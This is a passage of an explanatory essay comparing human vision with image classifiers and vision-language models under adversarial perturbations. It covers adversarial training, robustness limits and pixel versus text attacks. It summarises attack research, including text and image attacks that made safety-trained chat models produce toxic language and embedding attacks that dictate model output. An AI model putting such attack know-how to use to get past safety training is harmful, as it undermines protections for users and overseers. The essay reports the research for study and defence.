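All of these averages are above chance. Reviewers of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* asked whether the recalculated figures still supported Zhou and Firestone's modest conclusion that intuition is a better guide to machine errors than researchers had thought. They seem to, but we can't tell from them what people based their guesses on.

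Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were matching rough features such as color. A network had labeled one pattern, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong options were random, but 28.5% when the wrong options also suited the picture. Guessing would give 25%. For the orange curve, the suitable wrong options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network had labeled the patterns confidently when choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

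They also made their own static by a gradient search on a single network, and people couldn't match any of these images to its label better than chance. This result differs from the 29% in the table, perhaps because the two kinds of static were made differently. Zhou and Firestone mention that if you look closely at their static, you can often see a small object near the middle.

In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were well chosen. A label that almost all the networks shared was therefore no more obvious to people than one from a single network. Of the human experiments, this one best supports the alien-features reading.

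This support is limited, though, because the images resemble nothing in an ordinary photograph, so the labels may reveal little about how the networks recognize real volcanoes. The researchers also chose the difficult alternatives by eye, to fit each image.

Zhou and Firestone add that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is one. A classifier can't express this difference because it has to choose a label, so its "volcano" may only be the best available match. This defense is less useful for VLMs, which can answer in free text. When shown the altered ostrich, they could have reported an odd pattern that looked somewhat like an elephant, but they described people riding an elephant.

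### Eyes, labels and gradients

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) develops the case for fairer tests. It borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a creature or machine knows, and performance, what it does. For example, babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, but they drop their toys as if they didn't because they have poor control of their hands.

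A difference can also remain when the test is fair. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

People see sharply and in full color only near the center of gaze, while a network may receive every part of an image at the same resolution. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people usually don't. Firestone recommends giving machines some human constraints and people some machine ones. Elsayed and colleagues had already done both by giving the networks a blurring filter and having people answer with one of two buttons.

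The limits of eyes and screens may fully explain why the smallest perturbations don't fool people. In a famous example from 2014, a network labels a panda "gibbon" after a change smaller than one step out of 255. An ordinary image file can't store that change, so a person would see the original panda on screen. Zhou and Firestone reasonably conclude that such a case reveals little about human concepts.

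But the limits of eyesight can't fully explain why people and networks respond differently to these images. Dujmović and colleagues note that the same algorithm produced some images that people could decipher and others that they couldn't, and that networks also fail after obvious changes, such as an unusual color or pose. If people lean toward the target at 2/255, as later results suggest, their eyes pick up at least part of the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues also found no strong, reliable benefit from the blurring filter, which the earlier study had suggested might be important. People can often see grain in the picture at 16/255, so poor resolution is unlikely to be the main reason they still recognize the ostrich.

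The lack of gradients is a more serious obstacle to a fair comparison. Wichmann and Geirhos observe that people's answers provide no gradients, vary from trial to trial, and depend on what they saw before. In principle, a researcher could estimate useful changes to an image from the answers alone, as some attacks on closed models do, but the number of answers needed is discouragingly large.

A 256-by-256 color image has 196,608 values. Suppose the best possible perturbation at 2/255 would move people's choices by 20 percentage points, ten times the lean in the experiment. If the effects of the individual values are similar in size and simply add, a random pattern of the same strength would typically move choices by 20 divided by the square root of 196,608, or about 0.045 points. Bringing the measurement error for one pattern down to that size would take more than a million choices, and a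 search has to try many patterns.

The small leans, all from perturbations that researchers computed on networks, are therefore only a lower limit on how far people can be pushed.

### Shared features or visible traces of the target

Suppose a perturbation adds a very faint cat to the omelet image. People who call that version more cat-like are right, but their choice doesn't show whether the faint cat is also what misleads the network. The search may also have added a texture that causes most of the network's error without affecting people's choice.

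Some results suggest that people were responding to visible structure. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations at 16/255 with two types of network, convolutional (such as ResNet-50) and self-attention (such as ViT-S). When people were asked which of two perturbed images looked more like the target class, they chose the one made with self-attention networks about 60% to 63% of the time. Those perturbations contained more distinct edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edges.

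The same study found no sign that people responded more to perturbations that changed the picture more noticeably, such as a texture in a clear sky. This is some evidence against the explanation that people were responding to visible traces. But the study measured how much a picture had changed, and a faint contour that resembles a cat may change it very little.

If people and networks respond to the same features, the pictures that sway networks most should also sway people most. The correlations between people and a network that was not used to make the perturbations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Each pair of pictures received only about 24 human choices, so the measured lean for one pair is typically off by ten percentage points, more than the average lean. With this much error, even a perfect underlying match would produce only a modest correlation, so the figures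 are compatible with anything from slight to considerable overlap in the features people and networks respond to.

Veerabadran and colleagues favor shared features as the explanation, arguing that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They also argue that a resemblance between the brain and one type of network can't be the main cause, since perturbations from both types of network affected people. This explanation is plausible and would place the results between the two readings. But visible traces explain the same choices with fewer assumptions, and they would also count as shared features if the networks' errors turned out to depend on them.

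Blurring could help to separate the two. Researchers could blur the perturbation in small steps before adding it to the ostrich photograph, which would stay sharp. At each step they would ask people whether this version or one with the perturbation mirrored looks more like an elephant, and ask VLMs to describe the unmirrored version. If people stopped favoring the unmirrored version at about the same step at which the models stopped making the error, that would suggest that both depend on the same part of the perturbation. If people still favored it after the models had gone back to describing an ostrich, what people noticed was not enough to fool the models.

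## Networks trained to resist perturbations, and what they share with people

The perturbations in those human experiments came from ordinary networks, which are easy to fool. Perturbations computed on networks trained to resist attack affect people much more strongly. If the fragility of ordinary networks is an artifact, removing it through training should preserve humanlike categories or make them easier to see. Several groups have tested this prediction.

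### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low error on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low error after an attacker has altered each picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network $f_\theta$, and $L$ is its error on a picture $x$ with the label $y$. The attacker controls the change $\delta$ and the developer controls $\theta$, so training alternates between the two. It first uses a few steps of projected gradient descent to find a $\delta$ that raises the error, then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the error on the altered picture under its original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*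 (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with the usual ten attack steps, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The made-up network described earlier told ostriches from elephants by neck length and feather texture. Together, the two features favored the right answer by 1.3 on ordinary photographs but the wrong one by 0.8 under attack. Neck length alone favored the right answer by 0.8 on ordinary photographs and by 0.7 under attack. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network to stop using texture, even though this reduces the margin on ordinary photographs by 0.5.

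If the network had used only the neck but measured it unsteadily, the same training would have made the measurement steadier instead. We therefore can't tell from a gain in robustness which interpretation is right, and have to look at what the trained network responds to.

### Perturbations that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people pictures that they had perturbed using four versions of ResNet-50. One was ordinary, and the other three were adversarially trained with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 online participants saw each picture at the center of the screen for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine kinds of animal, from dogs and cats to crabs and insects.

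Perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 30, computed on the network trained to resist perturbations of norm up to 3, changed about 90% of people's answers. Perturbations of the same size computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Someone who recognized nothing and guessed among nine buttons would also give a different answer 89% of the time, so the 90% is less informative than it looks. The targeted attacks are better evidence. When Gaziv and colleagues perturbed a picture toward a chosen animal, people reported that animal about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending the picture with a random photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect. The perturbations also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet (55%) and on random noise (70%).

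These perturbations are large. In a 224-by-224 picture, a norm of 30 means a typical change of about 20 out of 255, almost twice that of O-Attack at its usual budget. People can still recognize a picture with random noise of this strength, but a change of this size can also be used to draw something new. If the new values typically differ from the old ones by a quarter of the range, the budget is enough to repaint a square of 69 by 69 pixels, about a tenth of the picture. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that a budget above about 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in a target object.

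People who answered "bird" may have been right, because the altered picture now contained one. The results also don't meet the standard that Wichmann and Geirhos set with their banana and crocodile. The viewing time meets it, but the changes to the images are too large, since the standard's limit of 1% per pixel value allows a norm of only about 3.9.

The size of the perturbations alone doesn't explain the effect, though. Elsayed and colleagues allowed perturbations with a norm of up to 49, but these were computed on ordinary networks and raised people's error rate by only a few percentage points. The two studies used different tasks, but Gaziv and colleagues found the same contrast between ordinary and robust networks within a single task. The smallest change that makes the robust network classify an image as a bird evidently adds things that people also recognize as a bird. This is good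 evidence that the robust network and people use some of the same features.

The match between robust networks and people is incomplete. People needed about twice as much perturbation as a second robust network did before their answers changed equally often. All the networks were versions of ResNet-50, so other architectures might match people better or worse.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

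Guo and colleagues compared networks with a brain more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque, a late stage of the visual system that helps monkeys and people recognize objects. Each electrode site picks up the activity of nearby neurons. The researchers measured how far a small perturbation could move a site's response, relative to how much that response ordinarily varies from picture to picture:

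$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered pictures. If a site's firing rate has a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and the worst perturbation changes it by 20, the sensitivity is 0.5. The same formula applies to a single unit in a network.

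Guo and colleagues could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they fitted a network to recordings of its neurons and used that network to design the perturbations. They showed the monkey the perturbed pictures, used its neural responses to improve the fit, and repeated this over six days. At the smallest size limit, the perturbations from the last day changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as those from the second day. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the best starting point for the fit by three criteria.

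Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The true gap between the robust networks and the neurons could be larger, because the monkey's figure is a lower bound. An attacker with full knowledge of its brain could presumably change the neurons' responses more.

At a perturbation norm of 1, people who saw a clean and a perturbed picture in quick succession detected the difference 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. A norm of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favorite. At a norm of 10, responses averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favorite category. Yet the perturbed pictures usually didn't look like the site's favorite category.

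Monkeys recognize objects well, and people don't seem to mistake dogs for other things after such small changes, though these responses alone might suggest that the monkey had alien concepts. Guo and colleagues call this mismatch an apparent paradox. They leave open whether primate recognition is more fragile than anyone has shown or the brain corrects the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many.

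If the brain does correct these errors, a single unit's sensitivity is weak evidence about the concept that the whole system uses. This favors the artifact reading, since a system could have ordinary concepts even if its parts are fragile. It also weakens the comparison in the paper's title, because networks whose single units are as steady as neurons may still combine their signals less well than the brain does. The sample is also small, with all the sites in one animal.

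### Robust networks compared with each other

If adversarial training removes quirks that differ between networks, robust networks should also be more alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, reported that they are, even when their architectures differ.

Ordinary comparisons of networks can overstate their similarity because features occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network that recognizes cats by their eyes and another that recognizes them by their ears. The two networks' internal vectors would vary together on any set of cat photographs. To separate such features, Jones and colleagues altered an unrelated picture until the first network gave it the same internal vector as the cat. The altered picture should contain the eyes but not the ears, so the second network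 won't recognize a cat in it. By this measure, networks with different architectures were less alike than researchers had thought, but they became more alike as their robustness increased.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and more datasets. On all three datasets, more robust networks were again more alike when compared using pictures altered to isolate each network's features. With ordinary pictures, the trend was clear on ImageNet but inconsistent on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

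On ordinary pictures, however, more robust networks agreed with each other less often about the label. Lower accuracy probably explains part of this, since two networks can be wrong in different ways. But when Klabunde and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the robust networks, agreement rose above that of ordinary networks, even though accuracy fell. The robust networks therefore seem to learn similar features but place the boundaries between classes differently.

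A method that measures which changes two networks both ignore gives a similar result. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarial training made even networks with different architectures ignore much the same changes. But all these networks went through the same kind of training. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compared adversarially trained networks with networks whose robustness comes from random variation in their units, like that of biological neurons. The two kinds arranged their representations differently, so robust networks don't always represent their inputs in the same way.

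### How robust the best networks are

Adversarial training hasn't made networks anywhere near as robust as people seem to be. The usual test applies the attacks in AutoAttack to CIFAR-10 pictures, changing each color value by at most 8/255 of its range. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record with a network that classified 73.71% of pictures correctly under attack. Robustness lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 93.68%, about six percentage points below the best ordinary networks, which are close to 100%. Later that year, Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised the record to about 75% with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the signals inside an adversarially trained network.

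Bartoldson and colleagues also worked out how much further scale could take this approach. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the error with a formula. When the synthetic pictures are as good as real ones, it reduces to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. The fitted values imply that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Coming close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

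This is a long extrapolation from one family of networks on very small images. A better training method would change the curve, but none has clearly appeared. In *When Images Fool AI Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University says progress has flattened, with no significant breakthroughs in five years. He also thinks adversarial training is harder for generative models because they are larger and more complex, although researchers have put robust encoders into open VLMs.

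### When the attack changes the right answer

Some of the remaining errors may come from the attacked pictures rather than the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or added a different one. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

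If people would have labeled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this is close to the plateau their formula predicts. I would not put much weight on the match, since the pictures were designed to fool one particular network, and attacking a different network would produce different pictures.

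Another problem with the human accuracy figure is that the three people tested belonged to the research team. They also got only 85% to 89% of the unaltered pictures right, judging from the reported averages, compared with about 64% of the attacked ones. Some of their errors on the attacked pictures therefore come from objects that are hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels.

Still, even attacks at 8/255 could change what people saw. This agrees with the results of Gaziv and colleagues. The budget per pixel value was much smaller than theirs, but the pictures were also much smaller. A benchmark with a fixed budget will therefore count some humanlike answers as errors. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

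The other 1,902 pictures, 72% of those that fooled the network, remained valid by the study's rule. So people could still read most of the pictures that fooled even the most robust network of its time. That network's categories may overlap with people's more than an ordinary network's do, but they are far from identical to people's.

### A defense whose perturbations looked right

In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that didn't depend on adversarial training. Their network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts. It makes a separate prediction from each of several layers, and a voting rule keeps any one confident layer from deciding the answer. The idea is that a perturbation would have to work at every resolution and in every layer at once.

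They reported robustness close to or above the best published results, using a small fraction of the computation. Perturbations computed on the network also looked like the target class, and the same search could turn the network into a crude image generator. This seemed to match the artifact reading's prediction that humanlike categories would emerge once the network processed the picture more sensibly.

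But randomness can make a network look more robust than it is, because it disrupts the gradient search for errors without removing the errors. The RobustBench leaderboard generally limits entries to networks without randomness for this reason. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues adapted their attack to the noise and the voting rule. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell from about 62% to below 15%.

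Recognizable perturbations and robustness usually go together. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 38 systems, including VLMs, by checking whether the gradient at each pixel followed the edges and shapes in the picture. Their score, calculated from a few public photographs without any attacks, ranked about 84% of pairs of models by robustness in the same order as standard attacks did. The multi-resolution network is an exception. Noise and low-resolution copies tend to remove fine detail from a gradient, so the network's perturbations could look like the target even though it had other weaknesses.

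Recognizable perturbations can show that a network responds to something people recognize, but the network may also respond to other things, and an attacker needs to exploit only one of them.

### What the training adds

Adversarial training teaches a network a fact about human vision, that small changes to the pixels don't change what a picture shows. So robust networks might resemble people because developers built in this human trait, and the resemblance might reveal nothing about ordinary networks. The same worry applies to the lower-dimensional regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured in robust networks.

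This objection is serious for the convergence between robust networks. They were all trained to ignore the same small changes, so some convergence was almost inevitable. That training also explains why the perturbations that fool them are visible. Features that resist small changes can only be reversed by large ones, which people can usually see.

Training a network to ignore small changes doesn't explain why the visible changes look like the right animal, because that rule contains no information about animals. A network could follow it and still recognize crabs by wet sand, in which case the perturbations would add sand. People might sometimes guess "crab" from sand, but a 60% success rate across nine animals suggests that the networks had learned something about the animals themselves. They must have learned it from labeled photographs, which ordinary networks also train on.

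Training on other kinds of altered pictures has given narrower results. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks further on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric shapes. The networks learned to cope with new arrangements of the shapes but not with new colors, so they seem to have gained little robustness beyond the kind of alteration they were trained on. Six people, by contrast, labeled more than 93% of such pictures correctly at every level of opacity. The alterations were plainly visible, however, so the result may not apply to training against small perturbations.

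It is harder to tell whether ordinary networks already have the humanlike features or adversarial training creates them. Jones and colleagues found that the representations of robust and ordinary networks overlap asymmetrically, which probably means that ordinary networks respond to much of what robust ones respond to, and to a good deal more. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Uncovering Universal Features*, likewise suggest that the features of one slightly robust network could help explain every non-robust network trained on the same kind of data.

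A more direct test would freeze an ordinary network's weights and train only a new last layer to use whichever existing features resist attack. If perturbations computed on the resulting network steered people's answers, the original network must already have had the humanlike features. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the features could be present but too entangled with fragile ones for a single layer to separate.

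## Pixels against text: how much the attacker's freedom explains

All of these networks take pixels as input, and an attacker can alter a picture in far more ways than a sentence. Images may therefore be easy to attack even if a model's visual concepts are no worse than its verbal ones. The altered ostrich would then be evidence more about pixels than about how models recognize ostriches.

### Counting the choices

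Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pixels come from a fixed list too, but there are far more of them. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 color image can take up to 17 settings: the original, eight higher ones and eight lower ones. If one bit is a choice between two options, the attacker has

$$150{,}528\times\log_2 17\approx 615{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

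of choice. An attacker who writes twenty tokens, using a vocabulary of 100,000, has

$$20\times\log_2 100{,}000\approx 332\ \text{bits}$$

The comparison overstates the text attacker's freedom, because it allows the twenty tokens to be gibberish while requiring the pixel changes to stay small. If the attacker had to preserve the meaning of a twenty-word sentence, and each word had three acceptable substitutes, there would be about a trillion sentences to choose from, or 40 bits.

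But the number of options doesn't determine how easy it is to find a good one. Even 332 bits allow 10¹⁰⁰ different texts, far too many to try. The attacker needs a way to guide the search whether it is over images or text, and the extra pixels help only if the search can use them.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of pixel count. They shrank the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate classifiers at each size. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of the pictures. For a classifier built on CLIP that sorted vegetable seeds, this figure was ten times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. On a scale of 255 steps, the typical change fell from about a third of a step to about a tenth. Aiming at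 a particular wrong class took only slightly more change than causing any error, and the difference shrank as the pictures grew.

CLIP's encoder received every picture at 224 by 224, so a larger network input can't explain its result, though finer detail in the larger pictures might. The other classifiers took the pictures at their given size. A picture 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels wide, but the average squared change on the seeds never fell by that much, so the total squared change rose. The extra pixels let the attacker spread the change more thinly, which makes it harder to see.

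A more direct approach keeps the picture and the network fixed and limits which directions the attacker may use. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that networks remained vulnerable, but attacks took more effort as the share of permitted directions shrank. With only a few directions, attacks were difficult even at large budgets. So the attacker's freedom matters, at least when it is very small.

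### Gradients over pixels and over words

An attacker can move a pixel to a neighboring value, so the gradient's prediction of the effect is usually about right. Tokens have no neighboring values because their numbers in the vocabulary are arbitrary labels, so token 4,813 isn't a slightly larger version of token 4,812.

A language model turns each token into an embedding, and the gradient gives a direction in which to move that embedding. But almost no point in that direction corresponds to a token, so the attacker has to jump to the embedding of another token, which may be too far away for the gradient's prediction to hold.

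Suppose an embedding is a single number $u$, the current token is at 0, and the attacker wants to raise the score $u-u^2/2$. The slope at 0 is 1, so the gradient predicts that moving to 0.1 gains 0.1, which is close to the actual gain of 0.095. If the next available token is at 3, the gradient predicts a gain of 3, but the score falls by 1.5. Gradients can suggest which tokens to try, but the attacker then has to check their actual scores.

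The researcher Ashwinee Panda made the same point in Communications of the ACM, saying that working out what words to give a model is harder than changing a few pixels.

### Text attacks that missed known answers

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks for making chat models produce toxic language, which the models' training was meant to prevent. Existing text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a model with such training. Image attacks succeeded every time on all the open VLMs tested.

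The two tests weren't matched. The image attacks started from random noise and had no tight limit on how much they could change the image, so they show that an attacker can control what a model writes, but not that the model misrecognizes photographs. The final changes were still small, with an average Euclidean norm of 0.86 to 3.91 depending on the model. If the pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, the largest average corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 out of 255 in each color value.

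The poor results for text could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions for GPT-2, an older language model. For example, the model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", a closing bracket becomes likely instead. The researchers found such rare cases by trying huge numbers of contexts, then tested whether the search methods could find any context that worked.

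The better method solved only 11.1% of these tests, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Weak searches could therefore make a text model look robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would succeed against models like Vicuna too. Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a text search. According to Gupta and colleagues, the attacks it found also worked on commercial models from several companies.

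So harmful inputs existed in text too, but they were harder to find. This fits the view that the attacker's freedom mainly affects how easy the search is.

### Fort's scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) predicted from this view that networks are easy to attack when the attacker controls far more input dimensions than there are output dimensions to control. An image classifier, for example, uses 150,528 values to choose among perhaps 1,000 labels, a choice of only about 10 bits.

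With a language model, he could vary both sides. Instead of changing words, he changed the vectors that the model's first layer computes from them, and measured how many of the next tokens he could dictate exactly. The targets were random tokens, so the model's knowledge of language was little help. The results roughly followed

$$t_{\max}=\kappa\,\frac{f\,a}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, and $f$ is the fraction of each vector's entries that the attacker may change. The same change has to work on $n$ texts, each with its own target. $t_{\max}$ is the target length at which half the attacks succeed, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model.

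For Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose vectors have 2,048 entries, $\kappa$ is about 128, so an attacker who controlled one token's vector could dictate about 128 tokens. By the formula, an attacker who controlled only half of the entries could dictate 64 tokens, or 16 in each of four texts if the same change had to work on all four.

Fort also compared the bits an attacker controls with the bits of output they determine. If a vector has $d$ entries of $p$ bits each and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the number of input bits needed per output bit is

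$$\chi=\frac{d\,p}{\kappa\log_2 V}$$

For the smallest Pythia model, the ratio of input bits to output bits is $512\times16/(24.2\times15.6)$, or about 21.7. The ratio is fairly steady across the five Pythia models, ranging from 15 to 25, although the largest has 40 times as many weights as the smallest. For Phi-1, a model from another family, it is 49.

The comparison with words is the most relevant part. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort also searched for replacement tokens:

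| What the attacker changes | Output tokens dictated per input token | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| Vectors | 24.2 | 21.7 |

Vectors gave about 200 times as much control as words per token, but words were 2.6 times as effective per bit. Fort takes the closeness of the per-bit figures as support for his explanation, since most of the gap disappears once one accounts for the number of choices available to the attacker.

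How close they are depends on how the bits are counted, though. The calculation assumes that all 16 bits of each entry are useful to the attacker, which Fort doubts. If only six bits were useful, vectors would need about 8 bits per output bit, the same as words. If only two were, vectors would need fewer than 3. The search for words also went through the tokens only once, fixing each before moving to the next, and a better search might have needed fewer tokens.

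A larger difference from adversarial images is that Fort didn't limit the size of the changes. His vectors could end up anywhere, while an adversarial image has to stay close to the photograph. The law therefore measures how much an attacker can control, but doesn't show that small changes are enough.

### Language models attacked through their embeddings

Later work on compressing text supports Fort's numbers. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for a single input vector that would make an unaltered language model reproduce a given text. For lists of random words, one vector could reproduce 72 tokens with Pythia-410M and 139 with Pythia-1.4B. Fort's values were 70 and 128, under a different rule for success. With passages from books, which a model can partly predict, one vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568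 tokens. The number of tokens reproduced grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law suggests.

Text-only models are also easy to control when the attacker can use continuous inputs, so the ease of image attacks is not evidence that visual concepts are worse than verbal ones.

The vectors don't seem to encode the passages in a meaningful way. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found vectors that made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens without error. When they put such vectors in front of other tasks, models did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions, even when the prompt also contained the original text, and almost completely lost the ability to generate answers. Preventing the early layers from attending to the vector restored that ability. The researchers conclude that the vector steers the model's computation in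 a brittle way and isn't a summary the model can use.

This looks more like the artifact reading than the alien-features reading, because the vector exploits how the model computes and needn't contain any feature the model uses for ordinary text. But the vectors were again unconstrained, and an attack that stays close to real words might work differently.

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) comes closer to the case of the altered photograph. The researchers used a gradient to change a text's embeddings slightly, then looked up the token nearest to each altered embedding. These tokens were the same as in the original text, much as people would presumably still see an ostrich in the altered photograph. Yet the changes could substantially alter the model's representations. A user cannot type such a change, so it does not directly threaten a model that accepts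 only text.

*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) notes that many adversarial training methods for language models perturb embeddings because text is discrete. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training against larger embedding changes lowers an upper bound on the error when the input itself is attacked. Attacks on embeddings and attacks on text may therefore exploit related weaknesses, which an attacker can target less precisely by changing words.

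### Pictures turned into discrete tokens

The opposite test is to make images more like text. Some models first convert a picture into a short sequence of tokens. An encoder computes a list of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If each vector were a single number and the codebook contained only 0 and 1, then 0.2 and 0.3 would both become 0, and a small change would have no effect unless it moved the number past 0.5.

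This greatly reduces the information that reaches the rest of the model. With a codebook of 4,096 entries, for example, 128 tokens carry at most 1,536 bits, about as much as 92 text tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The rounding also removes the gradient, since the output stays constant until it jumps. If discrete inputs protected language models, these systems should be hard to attack.

They aren't, according to Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. They tested a tokenizer called UniTok on image classification, and a VLM that uses it on questions about pictures. The table shows average accuracy over three datasets for each task. It also shows what happened when they adversarially trained only the tokenizer's encoder, with a budget of 8/255, and left everything else unchanged:

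| Task and tokenizer | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Classification, retrained | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| Questions, original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Questions, retrained | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

The rounding gave little protection because the vectors before it still change smoothly with the pixels. An attacker can push those vectors far enough that they round to different codebook entries, or compute an approximate gradient that ignores the rounding. Targeted attacks also worked. At 4/255, the VLM described a photograph of a train at a station as a panda in a zoo enclosure.

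These results rule out the version of the bandwidth explanation in which a model is safe if its language model reads only discrete tokens. They are compatible with a version in which the attacker's freedom over the input matters. The attacker still chooses pixels here, and the image is rounded to discrete tokens only after a neural network has processed it. A text tokenizer follows fixed rules, so an attacker can't gradually nudge a word into a different token.

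The results in the retrained rows are harder to explain by the number of choices the attacker has. The pictures, the budget and the codebook were the same before and after retraining, so the attacker had as many choices as before, yet classification accuracy at 2/255 rose from zero to 65.1%. How the encoder responds to pixels evidently matters a great deal, regardless of how many pixels there are.

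Older theoretical work leads to a similar conclusion. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the vulnerability of common networks before training grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. But its experiments suggest that a form of adversarial training can largely remove this dependence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also doubt that high-dimensional geometry is enough to explain the vulnerability.

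The tokens also show what an attack leaves intact, because a second network can rebuild a picture from them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give examples for two kinds of attack. When the attack imitated another picture's vectors, the rebuilt picture looked more like that other picture. When the attack aimed only at a wrong label, the rebuilt picture stayed close to the original, and the model classified it correctly. In those cases, the tokens still held enough information to redraw the right object, but the model misclassified them. This favors the artifact reading for attacks on labels, though the evidence is a few displayed examples. The attacks behind the ostrich are more like the first kind, since they imitate another picture's embedding.

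Changing tokens isn't enough to cause an error, either. With another tokenizer, TiTok, even unsuccessful attacks changed about 125 of a picture's 128 tokens. The model could evidently still recognize the object, perhaps because many of the new tokens meant much the same thing as the ones they replaced.

### What the count leaves unexplained

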